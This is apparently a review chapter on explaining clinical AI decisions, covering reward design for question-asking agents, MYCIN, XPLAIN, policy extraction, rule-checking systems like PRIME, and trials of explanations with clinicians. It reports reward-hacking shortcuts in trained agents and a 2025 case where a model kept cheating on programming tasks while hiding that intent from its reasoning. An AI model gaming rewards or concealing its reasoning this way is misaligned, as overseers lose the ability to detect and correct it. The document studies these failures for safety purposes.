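### Which evidence the agent gathers

Agents that ask questions can also take shortcuts while gathering evidence. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, examined how training affects this behavior. They built three simulations in which an agent starts with an incomplete case, asks about one finding at a time, and then commits to an action:

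- **Refill triage.** The agent can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function or dehydration, before it decides on a refill of a blood-pressure drug or a painkiller.
- **Acute diagnostics.** The patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the agent can ask about 18 findings. Emergency treatment requires support from several of them.
- **Dosing.** The agent asks about up to six findings and chooses one of three intensities of blood-thinning treatment, balancing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

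A program called a verifier scores each case:

*R* = *U* − 0.03 *n*

*U* is the value of the chosen action given the patient's hidden condition, and *n* is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz knew every probability in the simulations, they could calculate the best possible strategy, including which questions to ask and when to stop.

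They trained a small medical language model, MedGemma-4B, with three reward designs. One used only the verifier's score. Another added credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition:

*R* + λ × (uncertainty before the questions − uncertainty after them)

Here uncertainty is the entropy of the possible conditions, which is zero when only one remains. λ sets the size of the credit. In the last design, the agent learned to gather information and to choose an action in separate phases. Murphy and Saenz evaluated every agent with the plain verifier score.

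| Task and training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics, untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnostics, verifier score only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnostics, credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Diagnostics, separate phases | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |
| Refills, after imitating good dialogues | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, then verifier score only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
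| Refills, then credit for information | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training on the verifier score alone raised the average score in both tasks, but the agents asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best strategy was to gather four findings and start emergency treatment, which scored 0.83. The agent trained on the verifier score most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, which scored 0.17.

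The best strategy for diagnostics asks about 3.9 questions per case and earns the highest possible average under the verifier's scoring, so the scoring did not favor this shortcut overall. Training seems to have stopped at an easier improvement, avoiding the score penalty for questions. A developer who saw only the rising average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Credit for information helped in diagnostics but needed careful tuning. In the dosing task, where the best strategy is to ask about 2.8 questions, the agent asked 1.2 with λ at 0.03, 2.7 with λ at 0.1 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. In the refill task, the credit did not stop the decline on high-risk patients.

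The evidence that training shortened the questioning is stronger than the evidence that it harmed high-risk patients. The diagnostics test had only two high-risk cases among 60, and the refill test had seven. Murphy and Saenz repeated only the main diagnostics comparison, with three training runs for each design. The patients were artificial, with findings that were either present or absent. A larger model might behave differently.

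Murphy and Saenz checked which findings the agents requested but did not test any stated reasons. Their logs could still be used for a simple check that catches some unfaithful explanations. If a renewal agent never received a kidney result, a message that cites the result as the reason for its decision cannot be faithful, even if the patient's kidneys are failing. The check cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful, because an agent that received the result may have ignored it.

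### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could also train agents to give faithful explanations. Most attempts use planted hints, because developers can remove a hint to see whether it changed the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method that Hase and Potts published in 2026 improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

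That gap supports the objection that training on a test can teach a model to pass the test without making its explanations faithful. For example, the model might learn to mention any sentence that looks like a hint. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) openly accepts a similar risk by training on explanations that are "more likely to be judged as faithful," since genuinely faithful ones were not available.

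OpenAI researchers saw a more serious version of the problem in 2025. They penalized a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

The best reply is to evaluate the model on kinds of tests that were absent from its training. Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of edits to real conversations, with measured effects, to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not included, and on conversations from a different source. Both models improved substantially on both tests and came close to a stronger model that read the same conversations, so they had evidently learned more than the format of one test.

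The reply is much weaker for the free-text explanations that doctors would read. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write such explanations, the larger model's accuracy at identifying the influence of planted hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviors, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do but misled strong models, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

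Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. A different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior as well as the first model did. This may not matter to a doctor, because a tester can check a prediction wherever it came from.

A hospital could therefore require a prediction of this kind with every explanation and check a sample by rerunning the edited cases. It could keep some types of edit secret so that the developer doesn't train the agent specifically to pass the check, much as the regulator at Darlington did not announce which part of the redesigned software it would review.

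## Built systems that tie explanations to written clinical rules

Edited cases are easier to judge against a written rule. Several groups have built clinical software around such rules or tried to attach them to an agent that learned its behavior from data. The oldest of these programs contained only written rules, yet their builders found that quoting a rule didn't answer many of the questions a doctor or student might ask.

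### How MYCIN replayed its rules

MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotic program of the 1970s, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, the program concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that a bacterium was *Neisseria* if it was round and its Gram stain, a standard dye test, was negative. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into English. Every rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a sentence template containing blanks. The program filled in the blanks to produce a readable version of any rule, including rules that experts added later.

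While it ran, MYCIN also recorded its goals in a tree, with the rules it had tried for each goal and why some had failed. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply, separating the conditions it has established from the one still open. Typing WHY again moves up the tree to the next goal, and HOW moves down to the rule that established a particular fact. When the doctor asks how the program established that the Gram stain was negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

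The feature began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Such an explanation is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program prints the same rule that it runs. It can still be wrong. If the doctor had mistyped the stain result, MYCIN would have presented her mistake as an established fact.

William Clancey found a different gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program did not include this explanation and could apply the rule without it, so a student who asked for the reason would have seen only the rule.

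Some reasons were hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. In other places the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often considered a disease first only because of the rule's number.

Adding the missing reasons was difficult. Physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey doubted they were reporting steps they consciously took. A causal explanation can also continue down to chemistry, so someone has to decide where to stop. For 40 rules about bacterial meningitis, Clancey wrote a program that related each rule to a standard sequence of events in which an organism enters the body, reaches the site of infection, multiplies and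 causes symptoms. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholic patients may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat, and that their defenses are weaker.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey wrote that he would now call such a justification a design rationale. He no longer thought it could prove a rule correct, because people can produce any number of justifications as circumstances change. He thought it was useful for helping people improve the rules, which is close to what Parnas and Clements wanted from their notes on rejected alternatives.

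### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a digitalis program

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, kept the design reasons where the program could use them in its explanations. He worked on an existing program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much higher than its effective dose. The program could translate its own code into English, so a doctor could learn that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 but not why. Other programs displayed sentences that a programmer had written in advance. Swartout objected that programmers can change the code and the sentences independently, so the two may stop matching.

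His solution was to have a second program write the advisor from two kinds of knowledge. The first was facts about causes. For example, low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more likely to start beats in the wrong place, and together they can lead to a fatal rhythm. The second was general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of its dangers. The second program matched this method against the facts, found two such conditions, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. It also saved every step of the derivation.

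When a doctor asked why the advisor required the potassium level, it could trace that requirement back through the derivation and print the causal chain. If she then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that mentioned the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN is probably the closest anyone has come to Parnas's practice in a clinical system. For large parts of a small program, Swartout's program-writer went further by carrying out the derivation that Parnas and Clements had recommended faking. Because it produced the code from the recorded reasons, they were faithful to the design as well as plausible.

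Writing the reasons down also exposed a medical error. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. But myxedema did not fit the general method, because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, so it belonged in a different calculation. This is a single anecdote, but it is more direct evidence that recording reasons can reveal a fault than anything in the published accounts of Darlington.

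The recorded reasons were incomplete. In one example, the program multiplies the dose by 0.8 because the patient's calcium is high, which reduces it from 0.25 to 0.20. The causal chain justifies reducing the dose but not the choice of 0.8. Swartout also left parts of the advisor unbuilt, including the routines for judging whether the patient was improving.

Swartout considered whether a program could recover the reasons from finished code, instead of recording them as the code was written. He thought it would need the same medical knowledge that XPLAIN used, and that more than one derivation might fit the same code. Recovering the reasons this way is less likely to work for a learned agent.

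### Extracting a tree from a learned policy

One way to get a readable rule from a learned agent is to train a simpler model to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their method, VIPER, has four steps:

1. Run the current tree (at first, the neural network itself) and collect the situations it meets.
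2. Label each situation with the action the network would take.
3. Train a new tree on all the examples so far, giving more weight to situations where a mistake is costly.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a situation *s* is the gap between the best and the worst action in the network's own estimates of future reward:

*w(s)* = max *Q(s, a)* − min *Q(s, a)*

Suppose a sepsis policy rates its best and worst actions at 0.90 and 0.88 for a stable patient, and at 0.85 and 0.35 for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. The gap is 0.02 for the first patient and 0.50 for the second, so the second would count 25 times as much, and the tree would use its limited branches on cases like hers.

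Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks. For a simplified version of Pong, they tried to prove that the tree never loses. They first found a case where it lost and fixed this by lengthening the paddle, a change that has no clinical equivalent.

The proof also needed exact equations for the ball's movement, and nobody has such equations for a patient with sepsis. Engineers could still prove properties of a clinical tree's output, such as that it never recommends more than a certain dose, but they could not prove that patients will survive.

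*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace a decision through one of VIPER's deep trees but cannot work through the calculation themselves. This is a fair criticism of the tree as a document, but a single case can be easier to work through, since a well-balanced tree with 1,000 nodes needs only about ten tests to reach a decision.

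Later researchers have applied the idea to treatment, with mixed results. In *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024) turned a learned policy for the blood thinner warfarin into a dosing protocol. They report that the protocol is as easy to understand and use as current ones and outperforms the baseline dosing algorithms.

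In *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024), simplicity came with worse performance. The shallowest decision tree scored below zero on the study's measure of change in blood oxygen, on which a neural network did very well. Some of the distilled tree's branches matched bedside reasoning, but many divided patients at points that did not fit the expected physiology. Like Clancey's students, a doctor reading the tree would see the rules but not the reasons for them. She could still spot the odd branches and object to them, which she could not do with the network.

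Quoting the tree's branches is a faithful explanation only if the hospital runs the tree itself, which is the kind of interpretable model Rudin recommends.

### Checking the kind of evidence a rule uses

An extracted rule, or one drafted by a language model, may rest on the wrong kind of evidence. In April 2026, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues described a check for this in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*. They work in genetics, where laboratories search a patient's DNA for variants that could cause disease, and write their rules in a small language made for the purpose.

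The rules form a list, and the first one whose condition holds decides the case. In a published example, a variant fails the first 13 conditions and meets the fourteenth, which selects it because the patient has a different variant in each copy of the gene. The full list has 21 steps and picks 55 variants out of 5.6 million. A reviewer can see which step decided each variant and which steps came before it.

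Each piece of evidence also carries labels for its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and the method that produced it. A "meta-predicate" specifies which labels a rule may use, and software checks this before the rule handles any data. The check fails if, for example, someone edits a rule about single variants to use a measurement of whole genes. According to Bouzinier and colleagues, established languages for clinical rules, such as Arden Syntax, check a rule's form but not whether its evidence is appropriate.

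For metformin, a meta-predicate could require the kidney check to use a laboratory measurement. This would reject a rule that relied on the patient's statement that her kidneys were fine, unless someone had labeled that statement as a laboratory result. The language also cannot reason about time, so other software would have to check whether a test was less than twelve months old.

### A specification that runs alongside the agent

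Checking rules in advance does not help if the agent then ignores them. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, July 2026) proposes a separate program that checks every action of an agent against a written specification before the action takes effect. One example specification requires an agent that suggests drug doses to cite an approved pharmacology source for every suggestion. The program also checks each suggestion against the patient's allergies and current drugs. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the suggestion and alerts a person. These checks apply even if text in the patient's chart contains instructions to the agent.

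The specification also names the committee responsible for it and the two officials who must approve changes. Whenever the program blocks something, the log records the clause and version that applied. This would meet the condition about keeping documents up to date with changes better than most of the systems described here do.

As written, however, the example would approve metformin for a woman with a filtration rate of 26, because the conflict check receives her allergies and other drugs but not her laboratory results. These would be easy to add once someone noticed they were missing. The citation rule is also weak, because it requires a source but doesn't require that the source support the dose.

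### PRIME: reporting only what the checks support

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), published in October, applies a similar restriction to an agent's conclusions. Before the agent sees a case, someone fixes the combinations of checks that justify each conclusion. A program outside the agent records the result of every check in a ledger and releases a conclusion only if the ledger contains a complete combination for it. The program also points the agent to unfinished checks that could justify a stronger conclusion, and can run them itself if the agent stops early. The user reads a fixed template that lists the conclusion and the checks behind it, instead of the agent's own prose.

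Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. A plain agent reported unsupported conclusions in 13.0% of tasks. Giving it more information, including the rules and its own ledger, raised the figure to 26.7%. With PRIME it was zero, which the design guarantees because the benchmark's answer key used the same rules and the checks were exact. The more useful finding is that an agent often broke rules it had been given, although it used a language model from 2024 and newer ones might do better.

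Blocking alone lowered the agent's score for supported conclusions from 38.0 out of 100 without PRIME to 30.1, because the agent often stopped too soon. Directing the agent to unfinished checks raised the score to 45.5, and running those checks automatically raised it to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

Khosravi and Huo also proved where any remaining errors must come from. Provided that the program outside the agent works correctly,

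P(wrong conclusion) ≤ P(the rules allow a false conclusion) + P(a recorded check is wrong)

If the rules were wrong in at most 1% of cases and a check was wrong in at most 2%, users would see a wrong conclusion in at most 3%. An engineer can estimate the two error rates separately and work on the larger one.

Both terms mattered in the less artificial experiments. On 240 tasks where a language model had to judge some of the evidence from text, PRIME reported false conclusions in 4.6%, slightly more than the 4.2% for the same agent without PRIME. Requiring a second, agreeing judgment reduced PRIME's rate to 0.8%, but it also required extra model calls and slightly lowered the score.

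The other experiment used rules that a language model had written from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. PRIME reached a conclusion for 92.5% of 600 real trial registrations. For 3.2% of the 600, its conclusion was stronger than an independent tracker's. Most of these errors came from the rules. In a larger set of 1,999 registrations, 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions involved a type of deadline extension that the language model had left out. With a second set of rules, written by a coding assistant, PRIME reached unsupported conclusions in about 1.7% of cases, but it reached any conclusion in only about 27%.

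### The metformin rule under PRIME

A team could give the kidney check for renewals to PRIME in this form, with referral as the result whenever the ledger supports nothing else:

| Conclusion | Checks that must all succeed |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The result is this patient's; it is less than twelve months old; the rate is at least 45 |
| Refuse | The result is this patient's; it is less than twelve months old; the rate is below 30 |
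| Refer to clinician | None |

The next table follows some possible failures through these rules.

| Failure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent approves a renewal without opening the laboratory results | Blocked, because no recorded check supports it |
| Agent A refuses a woman of 84 whose rate is 70 | Blocked, because age is not among the grounds for refusal |
| The only result is three years old | Blocked, and the request goes to a clinician |
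| The agent reads a rate of 26 in a scanned letter as 62 | Approved |
| The rate was 48 eight months ago and has since fallen to 28 | Approved |
| The team forgot to write a rule for metabolic acidosis | Approved for a patient who has it |

PRIME also removes most of the difficulty with Agent A's first patient, the 84-year-old woman with a rate of 26. Agent A would refuse her because of her age, but the service can release a refusal only if the ledger contains a rate below 30. The message citing her rate is therefore faithful to the service as a whole, regardless of what happened inside the agent.

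The misread letter is more troubling because every later step works correctly. The ledger shows three successful checks, the message gives a rate of 62 with the right date, and an auditor comparing the two would find nothing wrong. If the laboratory sends its results as structured data, an exact check avoids the problem. For scanned letters, a second model could read the number independently, though both models may make the same mistake on a smudged digit.

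### Tracing each value to its source

An auditor would be more likely to catch the misreading if the ledger pointed to the letter. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) describe a service they built around such records, which they call provenance. The records show where each piece of data came from, what the software did with it, and who was responsible.

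Huynh and colleagues' method starts from an explanation requirement that states the audience, the minimum content and a model sentence. An engineer works out which data the sentence needs and makes the application log them. The engineer then writes a query that retrieves the data from the log and a template that puts them into words. Huynh and colleagues chose templates over a language model because the law requires these explanations to be precise and not misleading. They tried the method on simulated credit card applications and school places, and some sentences took as little as two hours of work.

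From the sample sentence for a rejected credit card, the applicant learns, accurately, that an automated system used her application and a score from a credit agency, but not whether the score was the reason for the rejection. For a learned model, provenance is a record of what went in and what came out. In the metformin service, a doctor could use that record to prove that the agent had received the kidney result and to see the original letter, but not to prove that the result had determined the refusal.

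### Which systems exist

These systems differ greatly in how much their builders finished, and none of the recent ones has evidence from live patient care behind it.

| System | What exists | What the builders tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | A complete consultation program | Infections, including meningitis |
| XPLAIN | The program-writer and major parts of the advisor | Worked examples |
| VIPER, from Bastani and colleagues | Working extraction and proofs | Pong and pole balancing |
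| Warfarin protocol, from Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues | A distilled dosing protocol | Comparison with other dosing algorithms |
| Evidence labels, from Bouzinier and colleagues | An open-source proof of concept | A public set of genetic variants |
| Dosing specification, from Kumar and Jha | An example on paper; their unfinished prototype is for data pipelines | Nothing yet |
| PRIME, from Khosravi and Huo | A working program | Public records |
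| Explainability-by-Design, from Huynh and colleagues | A working explanation service | Simulated credit and school decisions |

### Whether a written rule makes the learned part unnecessary

If a team can write the rule, it may not need a learned agent. This objection is hard to answer for the metformin table, because its eight cells fit into a few lines of ordinary code, which would need no training data and could display the rule it applied. Khosravi and Huo accept that a script is a viable alternative when the evidence is in known places and the checks are exact. In their results on the 600 trial registrations, a script that ran the checks without an agent had the same coverage, error rate and score as PRIME at its best.

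An agent might still be useful for finding the evidence. In one experiment, each fact could be in any of three fields. When only the minimum number of checks was allowed, PRIME's agent scored 51.5 and a script that tried the fields in a fixed order scored 40.3. With twice as many checks allowed, the script scored 58.5 and the agent, which tended to stop early, scored 48.8. Checking another field takes a hospital almost no effort, so the result is only a weak reason to use an agent when records are structured. The case is stronger when the evidence is in letters and notes that a script cannot read, but that is also where misreadings occur.

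A rule can limit a decision without determining it. Doctors cannot write a complete table for sepsis, but they can set a maximum dose or forbid sudden changes. Gross trained the sepsis policy in the COOL-MC study with a mechanism of this kind, called a shield. The shield checks each action the policy proposes against a set of permitted actions and replaces any action outside the set with a permitted one. The policy can still choose freely among the permitted actions.

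This arrangement satisfies Parnas's rule about heuristics only if every permitted action is acceptable, which nobody can guarantee for sepsis. Two doses may both be under the maximum when only one would save the patient. Even with its actions restricted, Gross's policy still seemed to choose among them based mainly on the previous dose, which is not a good basis for the choice.

When a shield overrides a dose, the explanation can truthfully cite the written rule that the dose broke. But if the policy is good, the shield will allow most doses unchanged, and the rule won't explain to a doctor why the policy chose them.

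## Trials of explanations with clinicians

When no written rule blocks a bad dose, the doctor who reads the agent's recommendation may be the last person able to stop it. Parnas and Weiss designed their reviews so that documents would expose errors to their readers. Experiments can test whether explanations do the same for clinicians. So far, explanations have often made clinicians slightly more accurate on average, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians notice when the system is wrong.

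### Trust, agreement and detection

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often the clinician's decision matches the system's. Detection is how often the clinician rejects wrong advice. An explanation could raise trust and agreement while lowering detection, and average accuracy would still rise if the system were usually right.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, but confusing ones can leave it unchanged or reduce it.

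Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to its influence. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose from the AI Clinician, or that dose with a ranking of the inputs behind it. The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour without the ranking and 85 mL with it. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Since nobody knows the best dose for such patients, the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether they detected bad advice.

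*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. In nine of ten studies, wrong advice made clinicians perform worse.

### Biased models with and without heat maps

The best-known test of detection is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three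 from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The maps therefore gave a clue to the fault, much as Agent A would if it cited the patient's age. But to use it, a clinician had to recognize that the colored area was bone, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using a shortcut. A sentence such as "The patient's age raised this score"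 might have worked better, but the trial did not include one.

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out that they recover more than half of it.

Clinicians may also not look at explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care physicians examined mannequins in a simulation suite and received safe or unsafe advice on treating sepsis. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no longer at the explanations that came with them.

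Other studies of medical images found small average gains from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with a model's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations as well. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The second increase was not significant.

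### Showing doctors a language model's reasoning

Written reasoning spares clinicians from having to interpret colored areas. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial of written reasoning, randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The control group had no help from AI, and each of the other groups saw GPT-4's output in a different format.

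| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

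The group with step-by-step reasoning also beat the group with a single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Part of this lead may come from GPT-4's better diagnoses in that format. The lead remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the output was correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, though this also removed the cases where AI help made the most difference.

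Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time if it did not. This suggests that errors in the reasoning had little effect on their decisions.

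In a smaller trial, reported in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of a model's suggested diagnoses and its reasoning separately. They gave 28 physicians in Chengdu five cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model and answered again, then read the model's reasoning and answered a third time. Their scores rose significantly after the suggestions, but the reasoning added no significant improvement.

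Physicians were far less likely to improve their answers if the correct disease was missing from the ten suggestions, whether or not they read the reasoning. The odds ratios were about 46 and 54, with intervals from about 6 or 7 into the thousands. These figures exaggerate the harm, because Yu and colleagues grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and a list without the correct disease was unlikely to improve anyone's answer. The physicians also rated such lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the error.

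Other results follow a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more favorable study, in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. That measure can rise even if only acceptance improves.

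Errors in AI output can still mislead doctors trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

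But doctors don't always defer to AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on six difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following it would have given them 31.8%. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a poor recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, a plain recommendation that a doctor can disagree with may sometimes expose an error better than more elaborate advice.

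### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Many clinical language models cite sources, which a doctor can check more easily than a model's account of its reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how such citations affect physicians working in dermatology. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

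Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of 87 in 736 decisions. Their behavior depended strongly on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA:

| | A passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
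| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were reasonable to follow citations that seemed supportive. In the 144 disagreements where a passage seemed to support CORA's answer and one side was right, CORA was right 121 times, or 84%. Even without apparent support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements, so the physicians who rejected most of its answers in that group were probably too cautious. But because apparent support is usually reliable, it is especially misleading when CORA is wrong. Physicians gave up 15 of their 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

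These results don't establish that the citations caused the mistakes. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those the answer had already persuaded may have found its sources more convincing. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations and none that simply reconsidered each question, so part of the overall gain may have come from reconsidering. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call their estimates of harmful reliance imprecise.

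### Why fluent reasons can mislead, and how to test for it

Doctors have learned from colleagues that a bad decision often comes with a bad reason. They may therefore treat a good reason as evidence that the decision is right. How far it should change their minds depends on a ratio:

odds that the advice is right, after reading = odds before × P(good reason, if the advice is right) / P(good reason, if the advice is wrong)

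Suppose a sepsis predictor's alarms are right 80% of the time, and a doctor expects a convincing reason with 95% of right alarms but only 30% of wrong ones. Reading a convincing reason should then raise her confidence in an alarm from 80% to about 93%. But if the system's text generator also produces convincing reasons for 95% of wrong alarms, the chance that the alarm is right remains 80%. She will be overconfident because the system justifies its mistakes more often than she expects.

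*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes another route to overconfidence. Step-by-step text resembles human deliberation, so readers may credit the system with abilities it lacks and defer to it as an expert. The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. Its argument is mostly conceptual, and the gain in Spitzer's trial is a reason not to accept so broad a recommendation yet. Requiring a test of each kind of explanation would be more proportionate.

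Such a test has to vary the advice and the explanation separately. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports the answer, evidence that contradicts it, evidence that merely concerns the same topic, or no evidence. In ten cases, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions that the explanation assigned to different patient features, without telling the clinicians. This can show whether clinicians read explanations at all. But experts had checked that the shuffled reasons did not match plausible situations, so the design cannot show how clinicians respond to a false reason that makes medical sense.

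To test whether unfaithful explanations lead doctors to accept more false alarms, researchers could train a sepsis predictor to rely on a known shortcut, such as the patient's ward. One group of doctors would see its alarms without reasons, a second would also see that the ward had raised the score, and a third would read a fluent but false explanation citing lactate and blood pressure. If the third group accepted more false alarms than the first, the false explanation would be the likely cause. None of the trials described above made this comparison.

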